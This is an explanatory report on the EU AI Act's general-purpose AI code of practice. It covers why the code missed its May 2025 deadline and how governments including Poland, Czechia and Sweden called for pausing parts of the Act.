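# The missed May 2025 deadline for the EU's general-purpose AI code and the calls to pause the AI Act

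## What the AI Act required, and by which dates

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages over several years. One set of rules covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini. To help companies follow those rules, the Act called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025. The code came out on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the rules took effect on 2 August. During the delay, governments, trade associations and European chief executives asked for a pause of up to two years, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, refused.

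### Models, providers and supervisors

The AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act explains that a model is a component, which becomes a system when someone adds further parts such as a user interface. Most of the Act covers systems, and a company's obligations depend largely on what the system is for. The rules on general-purpose AI models (GPAI models) apply to the model itself, however people later use it.

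The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products, as the European Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, add a rule of thumb that such a model has at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and is trained on a large amount of data. Gil Gasiola (2025), in *Delayed, Yet Full of Promise*, gives GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Mistral as examples.

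The Act imposes extra duties for a smaller group of models, GPAI models with systemic risk. These are the most advanced models at a given time, or others with an equivalent impact. The risks are of large-scale harm, and the Commission's examples include lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. Because nobody can measure such risk directly, the Act uses computing power as a proxy. It presumes that a model belongs to the group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission cited an estimate that training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were doing it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for instance because of its number of users.

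The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a GPAI model (or has one developed) and places it on the EU market, free or for payment. They apply even if the company is based outside the EU.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the AI Board both matter for the code. The board has one representative per member state, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. National authorities enforce many of the Act's rules on systems, but they do not supervise GPAI models. "The Commission has exclusive competence" for supervising those models, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026), which later amended the AI Act. The AI Office, which had to see the code finished, would therefore also supervise the companies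 waiting for it.

### Binding duties and a voluntary code

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text, applies to every provider of a GPAI model. A provider must draw up technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect rights-holders' notices reserving their works. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

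Article 55 places additional duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. A separate article requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the computing threshold or they learn that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets long in advance, so some of this work starts well before a release.

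All of that is binding law, but much of it is broad. A provider has to guess how much detail counts as "sufficiently detailed", for instance, and the code is meant to reduce that guesswork. Article 53 also requires providers to have a copyright policy. The final code makes this concrete, according to Marcelin and Apraxine, by committing signatories to use web crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website crawlers should not visit.

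Signing the code is voluntary. "The Code does not impose obligations", the European Commission wrote in its questions and answers on the final version. A company that declines to sign must still meet every obligation in Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55. It can prove compliance by relying on the code or by showing the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing brings some practical advantages in dealing with the regulator, but not a legal presumption that the signatory complies. Only harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from the European standards bodies, carry that presumption. In August 2025 Marcelin and Apraxine still expected those for GPAI models to be a few years away, so the code was the closest thing to an official manual that providers could expect by the time the duties began.

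The Commission ruled out using the code to define what a GPAI model is, to change the systemic-risk threshold or to deal with fines. It left the question of who falls within the rules to separate guidelines, which it promised before August 2025. A firm unsure whether adapting someone else's model made it a provider was therefore waiting for the guidelines as well as the code.

### Article 56 and the May deadline

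Article 56 of the EU AI Act sets the rules for making the code. It requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" the drafting. The Office may invite providers and national authorities to take part, and civil society groups, academics and other companies may support the work. The Office's role is therefore to convene, and it appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the writing. The AI Office and the Board must aim for a code that covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including how to keep documentation up to date, how detailed the summary of training content should be, the types and sources of systemic risk, and how providers should assess and manage those risks.

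The AI Act required codes of practice to "be ready at the latest by 2 May 2025." The Commission explained in its questions and answers that this was to give providers sufficient time before the duties became applicable on 2 August. Those 92 days are not long for a company that has to compare its own testing and security practices with a new document, change some of them, and get a senior executive to sign.

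The wording in force in 2025, which RGPD's *Article 56* reproduces, required the AI Office and the Board to assess whether the finished code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and to publish the result. The 2026 amendment gives this task to the Commission, which must take the utmost account of the Board's opinion. Article 56 sets no separate date for the assessment. A code finished on 2 May would still have needed to be assessed, and companies would have had to begin preparing before they knew the outcome.

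The Commission may also approve a code by an implementing act, a binding measure for carrying out an existing law. Approval gives the code "general validity" across the EU. The Commission must submit the draft act to a committee of experts from the member states, who can reject it by a qualified majority.

Under Article 56, if "a code of practice cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission may use an implementing act, adopted through the same committee procedure, to set common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55. Companies could not decline these rules as they can the code, so this fallback gave providers some reason to want the voluntary process to succeed.

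The Commission's power to set common rules if no code was ready was a weaker safeguard than it may look. The wording is "may", so the Commission was not obliged to use the power. The trigger date, 2 August, was also the day the duties began. Had the Commission waited until then to conclude that no code was coming, it would still have had to draft the common rules and take them through the committee, while providers would have had to meet their duties without a code or common rules to guide them.

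Article 56 sets no penalty for missing the May deadline. The sentence containing the deadline does not specify who must meet it, and the next sentence requires the AI Office to "take the necessary steps", which is a duty to make an effort. The article does not extend the providers' own deadline to match any delay in the code, or make the start of their duties conditional on having a code. The delay therefore left providers less time to prepare, with no legal consequence for the Commission.

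### The date a duty binds and the date a fine becomes possible

The table below shows the calendar as legislators originally adopted it. The dates come from the earlier version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and from the articles in the right-hand column.

| Date | What begins or falls due | Article |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibitions, such as the ban on social scoring | 113(a) |
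| 2 May 2025 | Code of practice due | 56(9) |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of GPAI providers, for newly released models | 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to fine GPAI providers, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101, 113 |
| 2 August 2026 | Rules for high-risk systems in sensitive areas (original plan) | 113 |
| 2 August 2027 | Compliance deadline for GPAI models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | 111(3) |
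| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products (original plan) | 113(c) |

GPAI providers appear three times in the table because the Act sets different start dates for their duties and for enforcement. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, a page from a law firm, gives the original wording, under which the whole Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless the article provides otherwise. Chapter V, which contains the duties of GPAI providers, applies from 2 August 2025. So does the chapter on penalties, "with the exception of Article 101", which allows the Commission to fine GPAI providers. The Commission's powers to demand documents, examine a model and order changes are in Chapter IX, which is not listed among the early chapters, so they also start on 2 August 2026.

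The GPAI duties apply from 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026. A company that released a new model in October 2025 without its documentation, copyright policy or training summary was breaking the law from the first day, but the Commission could not open a formal investigation or impose a fine until the following August. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, published by the European Commission, describes "technical compliance dialogues" between those dates, in which the AI Office received information from providers of the most advanced models and worked with them on their risk practices.

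The Commission's formal powers are much stronger. It can obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can also fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a worldwide turnover below €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger ones, which amounts to billions for the largest technology firms. The Commission has to consider how long a breach lasted, but neither Article 101 nor Article 113 specifies whether months before August 2026 count. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the powers took effect on schedule.

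The effect of the pause demanded in 2025 would have depended on which date moved. Postponing the application date would have lifted the duties for a time, while postponing only the enforcement date would have left every provider bound by them and delayed any penalties.

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, providers of GPAI models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models released on or after 2 August 2025 got no such grace period. The late code was therefore an inconvenience for companies with no launch planned, but it put more pressure on those about to release a new model, which included most of the leading developers.

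The high-risk rules in the table are a separate part of the Act. They apply to AI systems, and a company can fall under them without having built a GPAI model. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The rules also cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The GPAI code does not explain these duties. Companies were to rely instead on harmonised standards, which were also behind schedule. In 2026 the EU moved the two high-risk dates to December 2027 and August 2028, as the European Commission's updated *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* records, but did not change the GPAI dates.

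## How the 2 May 2025 deadline was missed

The code was running late well before May. When the AI Office called for participants in July 2024, the European Commission announced that the office planned three drafting rounds between that September and April 2025. In each round, the thirteen experts would present a draft, participants would comment in writing and in online meetings, and the experts would revise the draft. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session on 30 September. According to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the AI Office still expected to present the final text in April, at most a few weeks before the legal deadline.

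### The late third draft

The experts published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and a second on 19 December. The third was due in the week of 17 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), but it appeared on 11 March, about three weeks late.

The experts who chaired the working groups had asked for more time to reflect the comments they had received and make the text legally robust, according to *Drafting of AI code of practice faces at least one month delay* (Kroet, 2025), a Euronews article of 20 February. Under a new Commission timeline, the final code would come in May at the earliest. On 21 February, the Commission said on its website that the third draft was postponed to the end of the month or early March, according to *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (Agence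 Europe, 2025).

Some participants felt that nobody had told them about the delay. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complains of a delay of nearly a month "without communication from the AI Office". That is a little unfair, since the website carried a notice, though it was posted only on the Friday of the week the draft was due.

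In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs cited the 2 May deadline and wrote that "additional time for consultation and deliberation" would be needed. They also conceded that the draft lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version. The Commission was more optimistic in its announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which says the final code "should be ready in May".

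Written comments on the second draft closed on 15 January, and the experts planned to produce a third draft within 33 days. They took 55. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, which again left 33 days, this time for the final text. At the pace of the previous round, the experts would have finished around 24 May. This is only a rough guide, because a final version needs more care than a draft, but it suggests that the deadline was already out of reach in March. Slow drafting alone is a poor explanation for the further delay of nearly seven weeks, from late May to 10 July.

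### From "ahead of August" to 10 July

By 29 March the European Commission's timeline had become vaguer, with its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listing the final version as coming "From May 2025". On 22 April, ten days before the deadline, the Commission opened a consultation on its guidelines for general-purpose AI models. At the bottom of the announcement, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it wrote that it expected both the guidelines and the code "ahead of August 2025".

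That was in effect the first public admission that the deadline would pass, but it was easy to miss because the announcement did not mention 2 May. Two days later, *Commission seek AI guideline guidance* (2025), a summary of the same consultation by the law firm Lewis Silkin, gave May or June for both documents, so a company following the news that week could reasonably have planned for either date.

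On the day of the deadline, model providers got confirmation of the delay and learned that they might not see the code for a couple more months, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*, a report for the regulatory news service MLex. The AI Office also wrote to everyone taking part in the drafting. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news item of 7 May, quotes the message, which again gave the timing as "ahead of August 2025". The law firm Slaughter and May gave the new date as "by August" and noted that providers might have little or no time between the final text and the start of their duties on 2 August.

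From then on the dates became more specific, and slipped only slightly:

- On 12 May Lucilla Sioli, the Commission official who headed the AI Office, promised the code "before the summer", meaning July, as Newman (2025), in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*, reported.
- On 10 June MLex expected the code, the guidelines and the template for summarising training data in the first week of July, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice*.
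- On 2 July a source told Euronews that officials had pencilled in 10 July, as Kroet (2025), in *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period*, reported.
- On 3 July the Commission planned to present the code "in the coming days", according to Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025).

Participants saw an overview of the final text at a closing session on 3 July. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced publication on 10 July, 69 days after the deadline.

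### The official explanation

The AI Office gave participants two reasons in its message. It was "prioritising extended feedback cycles (as requested by all stakeholders)", and it wanted to give them four weeks to respond to the consultation on the guidelines. An official in the Office similarly told Euronews that the Commission had received "a number of requests to leave the consultations open longer" (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). Slaughter and May, writing just after the deadline, found no public statement from the Office explaining the delay.

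There is good evidence that people on opposing sides wanted more time. When the third draft slipped in February, Kroet reported that DOT Europe, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay. So did the Business Software Alliance, though it still called the overall timeline "extremely tight". News Media Europe, which represents press publishers and disliked the draft for different reasons, also preferred a late code "that gets it right". The experts also had a heavy workload. By March they had received 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

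The phrase "extended feedback cycles" describes the months after March less well. The published deadline for written comments was 30 March, and Corporate Europe Observatory wrote at the end of April that participants had sent their last comments and the chairs were finishing the text behind closed doors. *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by STM, an association of academic publishers, quotes the AI Office's explanation and notes that no date had been announced for the next formal round of comments. The next published version was the final one. Feedback continued, but much of it came through meetings. Civil society groups had their own workshop after the third draft, and one participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisers had said only minor changes were still possible.

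The second official reason was the guidelines on who falls within the rules, which could affect the substance of the code. In the consultation, the Commission proposed to presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if its training had taken more than 10^22 floating-point operations. It also asked when a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself. The chairs had written the third draft on the assumption that only a few companies would have models with systemic risk. If the guidelines had treated modified models broadly, many more firms could have faced measures written for the largest developers. Bertuzzi and Newman both reported that the effort to align the guidelines with the code was a cause of the delay.

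But the Commission controlled the timetable for the guidelines. It opened the consultation on them ten days before the code was due and closed it twenty days after, so waiting for the responses meant missing the deadline. The Commission already knew before the consultation that guidelines were needed, because it had announced them alongside the third draft. When the code appeared on 10 July, the guidelines had still not been published. The drafters may have aligned the two texts without publishing them together, so the guidelines could still have delayed the code, but they are unlikely to have been the only cause.

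### Winning over the companies

MLex reported that the delay was also due to an effort to win the support of the major AI companies while the US government was pressing for changes. The AI Office did not mention this in its message. Because the code was voluntary, it would have covered little if the largest developers had refused to sign. Meta's global policy chief, Joel Kaplan, had said in February that the company would not sign the code as it was then drafted.

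The Commission also had political reasons to want signatures. Marcelin and Apraxine describe how its priorities had moved towards competitiveness and simpler rules since the AI Act became law, while the code had to add detail to a law from the previous mandate. In an interview with Jahangir (2025) in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, Bertuzzi said that the Commission was under pressure to show that the Act did not hold back innovation, and that getting AI companies to sign was the best way to do so.

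This account has some official support. In May the AI Office official told Kroet that the Commission would assess whether companies intended to sign. The official also denied that US companies were "pulling back because of a change in the administration", but that doesn't contradict the account. Companies could stay fully engaged in the talks, and the Commission could still spend weeks making the text acceptable to them. By 10 June the Commission was holding bilateral discussions with leading developers to win their support, Bertuzzi reported. Kroet, citing an internal document, reported that the AI Office held a workshop on 2 July on the latest draft and the benefits of signing.

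Caroli and Uuk (2025) state the case most strongly, in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. They attribute the delay partly to criticism from US technology companies and the Trump administration, and say that the experts and the AI Office spent two months trying to accommodate industry's concerns, including in workshops open only to model providers. Both were close to the process, and neither was neutral. Laura Caroli had worked for Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, and Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting and supports strict rules. Their account of the workshops nonetheless agrees with the MLex reporting.

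US government pressure cannot explain the first delay. The US Mission to the EU sent its letter criticising the third draft in late April, according to *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* (Haeck, Politico, 2025). By then the third draft had come out three weeks late, and the chairs had asked for more time on the final one. Talks with companies better explain the later part of the delay, from the end of May to July. This is a fairly strong inference from reporting, but no Commission official gave the talks as the reason on the record.

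### Two accusations about wasted time

Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of a trade association for computer, communications and internet firms, gave Haeck a different explanation: "Months [were] lost to debates that went beyond the AI Act's agreed scope". De Champris added that one proposal had been "explicitly rejected by EU legislators", but did not identify it in the quoted remark or say how many months were lost to it.

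Disputes over scope clearly took up time. Large technology companies objected throughout that the drafts went beyond the Act, and the drafters added some ideas that they later dropped. The second draft, for example, contained preliminary "key performance indicators" for measuring whether signatories kept their commitments, which the third left out. None of this shows that the drafters would have met the deadline with a narrower text. CCIA Europe itself had called it "unprecedented" to finish such a code in only a couple of months, according to IAPP's *Report offers drafting recommendations for EU's general-purpose AI code of practice*. CCIA Europe also stood to benefit from the argument, since in June its *Making the Apply AI Strategy work* (2025) cited the missing documents as grounds for postponing the AI Act's timetable.

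Critics of the industry instead blamed corporate lobbying, though most of them were not mainly complaining about the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large technology companies of using privileged access to weaken the code. Model providers, unlike about 350 other organisations, had dedicated workshops with the chairs. The Commission had promised in December to share the minutes of these workshops with all participants, but the groups' sources said it never did. The Commission replied that everyone "had the same opportunity to engage in the process through the same channels". CCIA told Haeck that model providers made up only 5% of the interest groups involved.

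The European Writers' Council, which represents rightsholders, instead protested about a "rushed procedure" to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former AI* reported that in March seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen about the treatment of risks to fundamental rights. On 9 July a cross-party group of members objected to "last-minute" removals from the final text, according to Bertuzzi (2025). These complaints are about how lobbying changed the content. They are at most indirect evidence about timing, although the late removals suggest that the text was still changing in its last weeks.

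Some journalists mentioned lobbying alongside the delay. Stieffatre, in *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'*, described a drafting process that faced criticism and an "intense lobbying campaign by the digital giants". Caroli and Uuk go further and call company pressure a cause of the delay. The claim is plausible, but no published evidence shows how many days any particular company's demands added.

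The explanations are mostly compatible. Officials could describe a meeting with Google or OpenAI about the draft as extended feedback, while a campaign group could describe the same meeting as lobbying. CCIA Europe and its opponents also agree that arguments over the code's content took time, but they disagree about whether to blame the drafters for asking too much or the companies for resisting too hard. It seems doubtful that "all stakeholders" asked for the extension in the form it took, because civil society and rightsholders saw no new draft during it.

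The timetable and a lack of staff may also explain the delay. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that the AI Act's deadlines were unrealistic. Members of the Parliament had pushed for tight dates so that the law would take effect quickly, while the Commission was used to the slower pace of competition cases. The AI Office had spent almost a year looking for a manager for its AI safety unit and had not found a lead scientist. Several other guidelines under the Act also came out late, which is consistent with the timetable being part of the problem.

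### What the delay changed

The delay had very little legal effect. Providers' duties still began on 2 August. But once the code was published in July, the Commission could no longer cite an unfinished code as grounds for writing its own common rules.

The delay cut providers' preparation time from 92 days to 23. On 27 June Google's representatives met a member of Virkkunen's staff and asked about grace periods for the code and the guidelines, "given that they will be published only days ahead of their applicability", as Kroet reported.

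Companies could do some preparation without the final text. The third draft included a form for documenting a model, as does the final code. Developers of the most advanced models had less to work out on safety, since many had published their own safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Caroli and Uuk add that providers had known the August date since the previous summer. That is a fair point about the duties themselves, but a company deciding whether to sign the code needed to know what it would be committing to.

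The copyright provisions were the hardest part of the code to anticipate. According to Bertuzzi, leading developers were still "in the dark" about them on 10 June, less than eight weeks before the duties began. When the text came out, CCIA Europe complained that the copyright chapter had got worse and contained new measures, including specific requirements for search engines. A provider that had arranged its data collection around the March draft would have had to check that work again during the European summer holidays.

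Besides the code, providers needed the Commission's guidelines and the template they would have to use to summarise their training data. The Commission had planned to adopt the template in the second quarter of 2025. By 16 July the final code was available, but, as Gil Gasiola observed, the Commission had not yet published the template or the guidelines.

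## How postponing the AI Act became an option for governments

While the code slipped from May towards July, some governments began to discuss postponing parts of the AI Act. They borrowed the method from a short amending law that the EU had used in April 2025 to delay its new sustainability rules for companies. People in Brussels called that law "stop-the-clock" because it moved the application dates without changing the duties.

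### The sustainability precedent

The option of postponing the AI Act grew out of plans to change two other EU laws. One requires companies to report on their social and environmental impact. The other requires large companies to reduce the harm their business does to people and the environment, which the EU calls due diligence. In February 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying both through a package called Omnibus I (an omnibus is a law that amends several others at once). The package contained one directive that changed only the dates and another that changed the content. This allowed the Parliament and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states vote, to settle the dates quickly and argue about the content afterwards.

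The first directive postponed reporting by two years for large companies that had not yet started and for listed small and medium-sized companies, according to the European Parliament's *Sustainability and due diligence* (2025). It also gave the biggest companies one more year before their due diligence duties began.

The Commission has to propose a law of this kind, and the Parliament and the Council must then approve the same text. For this directive, the steps were:

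- On 26 February 2025 the Commission made its proposal, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).
- On 26 March the Council endorsed the text.
- On 1 April the European Parliament voted by 427 to 221, with 14 abstentions, to use its urgent procedure.
- On 3 April the Parliament approved the postponement by 531 to 69, with 17 abstentions.
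- On 14 April the Council adopted it.
- On 16 April the EU's Official Journal published it as the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025), and it entered into force the next day.

The proposal was adopted in 47 days, which the Council of the EU (2025) called "an extremely swift procedure". National parliaments normally get eight weeks to examine a draft EU law, longer than the whole process took, so the legislators used an exception for urgent cases. The Parliament and the Council also backed the same text, so they avoided a round of negotiations. About a third of the MEPs who voted on 1 April opposed the fast track.

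The directive's recitals give two main reasons for the delay. The Commission was about to simplify the rules, and legislators did not want companies to spend money preparing for duties that might soon change. For due diligence, they also wanted companies to have time to take account of guidelines that the Commission had yet to issue. Governments would soon make a similar argument about the AI Act. But some people distrusted the idea of pausing the Act, partly because the EU had delayed the sustainability rules in order to rewrite them.

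### The Polish note of 2 June

Poland held the rotating presidency of the Council in the first half of 2025, so it chaired most meetings of ministers and helped set their agendas. It had made simpler digital rules a priority. On 10 April, a week after the Parliament's vote on sustainability, it held a roundtable with Commission officials and thirteen industry groups, including BusinessEurope, the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU and DOT Europe.

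By May the idea of postponing the AI Act was public. *The European Commission considers pause on AI Act's entry into application* (2025), an article by the law firm DLA Piper, cited press reports suggesting that the Commission might postpone provisions that had not yet taken effect. By 27 May, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was asking for more time for companies, the news service Table.Media reported. Bavaria's digital minister also called for a moratorium that month and, in a Bavarian State Government press release (2026), claimed to have been the first in Germany to do so publicly.

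On 2 June, the Polish Presidency put the idea into an official note to the other governments, the Council of the EU's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025). The note includes a long table of problems and possible remedies. Under "Expanding compliance timelines", the remedy is to reuse the stop-the-clock mechanism from Omnibus I to postpone the application dates of technology laws "if compliance tools like standards are not available". The examples are the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products.

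The Polish Presidency presented the table as a summary of ideas that several groups of stakeholders had raised, "offered for further analysis", so this fell short of a Polish proposal to pause the AI Act. The entry on postponement takes up one row and does not specify how long a postponement would last or which parts of the Act it would cover.

The note also does not mention the code of practice. The phrase "compliance tools like standards" is broad enough to cover the code, and Poland's deputy minister would soon read it that way. But the note's other ideas for relaxing the AI Act, such as waivers or faster assessments for simple systems that companies produce in small numbers, are about high-risk systems. A minister reading the note on its own would probably have thought of the high-risk rules.

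### The meeting of 6 June

Telecommunications ministers discussed the Polish note on Friday 6 June, as item 10(d) under "any other business", according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2025). Some accounts, including Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, wrongly date the discussion to Thursday 5 June, when transport ministers met.

MLex correctly reported that the option of stopping the clock was "formally raised" at the meeting, but ministers were not asked to decide anything. According to the minutes, the Council "took note of the information provided by the Presidency", the same wording it used for Spain's quantum strategy and a workshop on the International Telecommunication Union. The summary of main results on the Council of the EU's page for the meeting, *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 June 2025*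 (2025), describes the Polish report without mentioning the AI Act.

Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister for digital affairs, promoted the mechanism in the public session, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. In an interview five days later, he warned against a pause without conditions. He said governments and standards bodies would have to use the extra time to finish the missing documents, or a six-month delay might leave everyone "in the same situation".

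Czechia made the most far-reaching request. Andrews reported that Jan Kavalírek, its deputy minister of industry and trade, suggested a two-year delay for every part of the AI Act that was not yet in force. *AI Regulation*, an article on the German technology news site heise, describes the Czech proposal more narrowly, as a two-year delay for "some parts" that had not yet taken effect. The broad version would have moved the start of the GPAI duties from August 2025 to August 2027, while the narrow one could have left that date unchanged.

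Wildberger told the meeting that Germany was "very open to reviewing the extension of implementation deadlines", as Table.Media reported, but did not suggest how long an extension should be.

Spain was the most sceptical. Its digital minister, Óscar López, supported simpler AI rules but not deregulation, and pointed out that the AI Act already offers companies help such as regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under an authority's supervision. "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks," López said. That left open whether Spain would have accepted a later date if the standards arrived late.

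Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called for a general moratorium on new digital rules. heise describes this as going much further than Germany's position, but a moratorium on new rules would not have postponed the AI Act, which was already law.

### What Virkkunen left open

Ministers could not start the process themselves because, as heise pointed out, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. The most important response therefore came from the Commission's Virkkunen, who said that a postponement of "some parts" of the Act should stay possible in case the standards and guidelines came late.

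Virkkunen's statement was conditional and concerned only "some parts" of the law. She also warned that the industry needed legal certainty, that the debate about a delay had "already created much uncertainty", and that companies had become less willing to engage with the process as a result. This was a problem for the Commission, which was trying to persuade model developers to sign the code, because a company that expected a postponement had less reason to commit itself in July.

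The Commission did little to clear up the uncertainty over the following weeks. Its spokespeople told reporters after the ministers' meeting, and again on 25 June, that "all options remain open". Disagreement inside the Commission may have been part of the reason. Kai Zenner, head of staff for Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told Andrews that the Commission was "heavily divided", with camps fighting each other.

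American pressure was also part of the context. Bertuzzi (2025) mentioned it alongside the late standards in *EU’s Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*. According to Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?*, an IAPP commentary went further and saw "a loss of nerve" in the talk of a pause, but accepted that a few more months for the high-risk duties might be necessary. No minister was reported as citing US objections as a reason for delay, although ministers would have had little incentive to do so even if those objections had influenced them.

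### Sweden takes the idea to the summit

In late June Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, became the first head of government to call for a pause. He told the Swedish parliament that it was confusing for the AI Act to come into force "without there being common standards", and warned that Europe could fall behind technologically. His office confirmed on 25 June that he would raise the matter at that week's European Council, the summit of EU heads of state and government, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure*.

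Kristersson did raise the AI rules at the summit, but apparently with little effect. Jessica Rosencrantz, Sweden's minister for EU affairs, reported back to a parliamentary committee on 30 June. The record, Riksdagen's *Uppteckningar vid EU-nämndens sammanträden* (2025), shows that Ukraine, the Middle East, security and defence, and the EU's role in the world dominated the summit. Rosencrantz left AI out of the opening report and gave it one sentence when answering questions. Rosencrantz said the prime minister had raised the AI rules and the need to get common standards in place, but did not mention a pause or any response from the other leaders.

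Eunews (2025) wrote that the summit "yields little" on competitiveness in general, although leaders told the Commission to continue simplifying EU rules. The European Council does not pass laws, so even a clear agreement would only have put pressure on the Commission to make a proposal. There is no sign that the leaders agreed to ask for one.

Sweden's call still mattered politically because a prime minister had now taken up a request that had come from digital ministers, and because it had the support of Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative in the European Parliament. Kokalari, too, wanted to pause only "certain parts" of the Act, and only if the standards were not ready.

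### Late standards and a late code

People calling for a pause often cited the delays to the harmonised standards and the code of practice together. Both were supposed to show companies how to comply, but they cover different rules with different start dates.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, were supposed to finish the AI Act's standards for high-risk systems in August 2025, a year before the main rules for those systems were due to apply. By early June they had delayed the standards until "well into 2026", according to DLA Piper. Companies that had expected about a year to adapt their products could now expect a few months, or possibly less.

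The code for GPAI models had a much shorter original margin of three months, and by early June 2025 it was a month late. Model providers then had eight weeks before their duties applied, while developers of high-risk software still had fourteen months.

The code and the standards for high-risk systems were both late, but neither delay justified postponing the other set of rules. A missing standard for recruitment software did not make it harder for a model provider to write a copyright policy, and an earlier code would not have helped a medical device manufacturer meet the high-risk requirements. If missing standards alone had been enough to postpone the GPAI duties, they could have been delayed for years.

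Governments relied on different grounds, as the table shows.

| Who | Reason given | Rules the reason applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Late standards | High-risk systems |
| Sweden | No common standards | High-risk systems |
| Poland | Late standards and late code | High-risk systems and GPAI models |
| Czechia | Scale and complexity of the requirements | Some or all rules not yet in force |
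| Spain | Gave no reason for a delay | None |
| Virkkunen | Standards and guidelines might be late | "Some parts" of the Act |

Germany and Sweden therefore had a case for moving the high-risk dates, but their stated reasons did not support a pause for GPAI models. Czechia's reason was broader, and closer to an objection to the original timetable than to a complaint about missing documents. Kavalírek said that meeting the requirements would take more time "given the scale and complexity", which would have been true even if every standard and guideline had arrived on schedule.

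Poland was the only one of these governments to make the argument about the code explicitly. In the interview reported in *EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025), Standerski said that pausing the GPAI rules should be an option if the code was not ready in time. Without the code, Standerski asked, "how should we introduce general-purpose AI in our countries?" But according to the same article, discussions inside the Commission had so far covered only the high-risk requirements. Virkkunen's remark about "some parts" of the Act was therefore less encouraging for model providers than it may have sounded.

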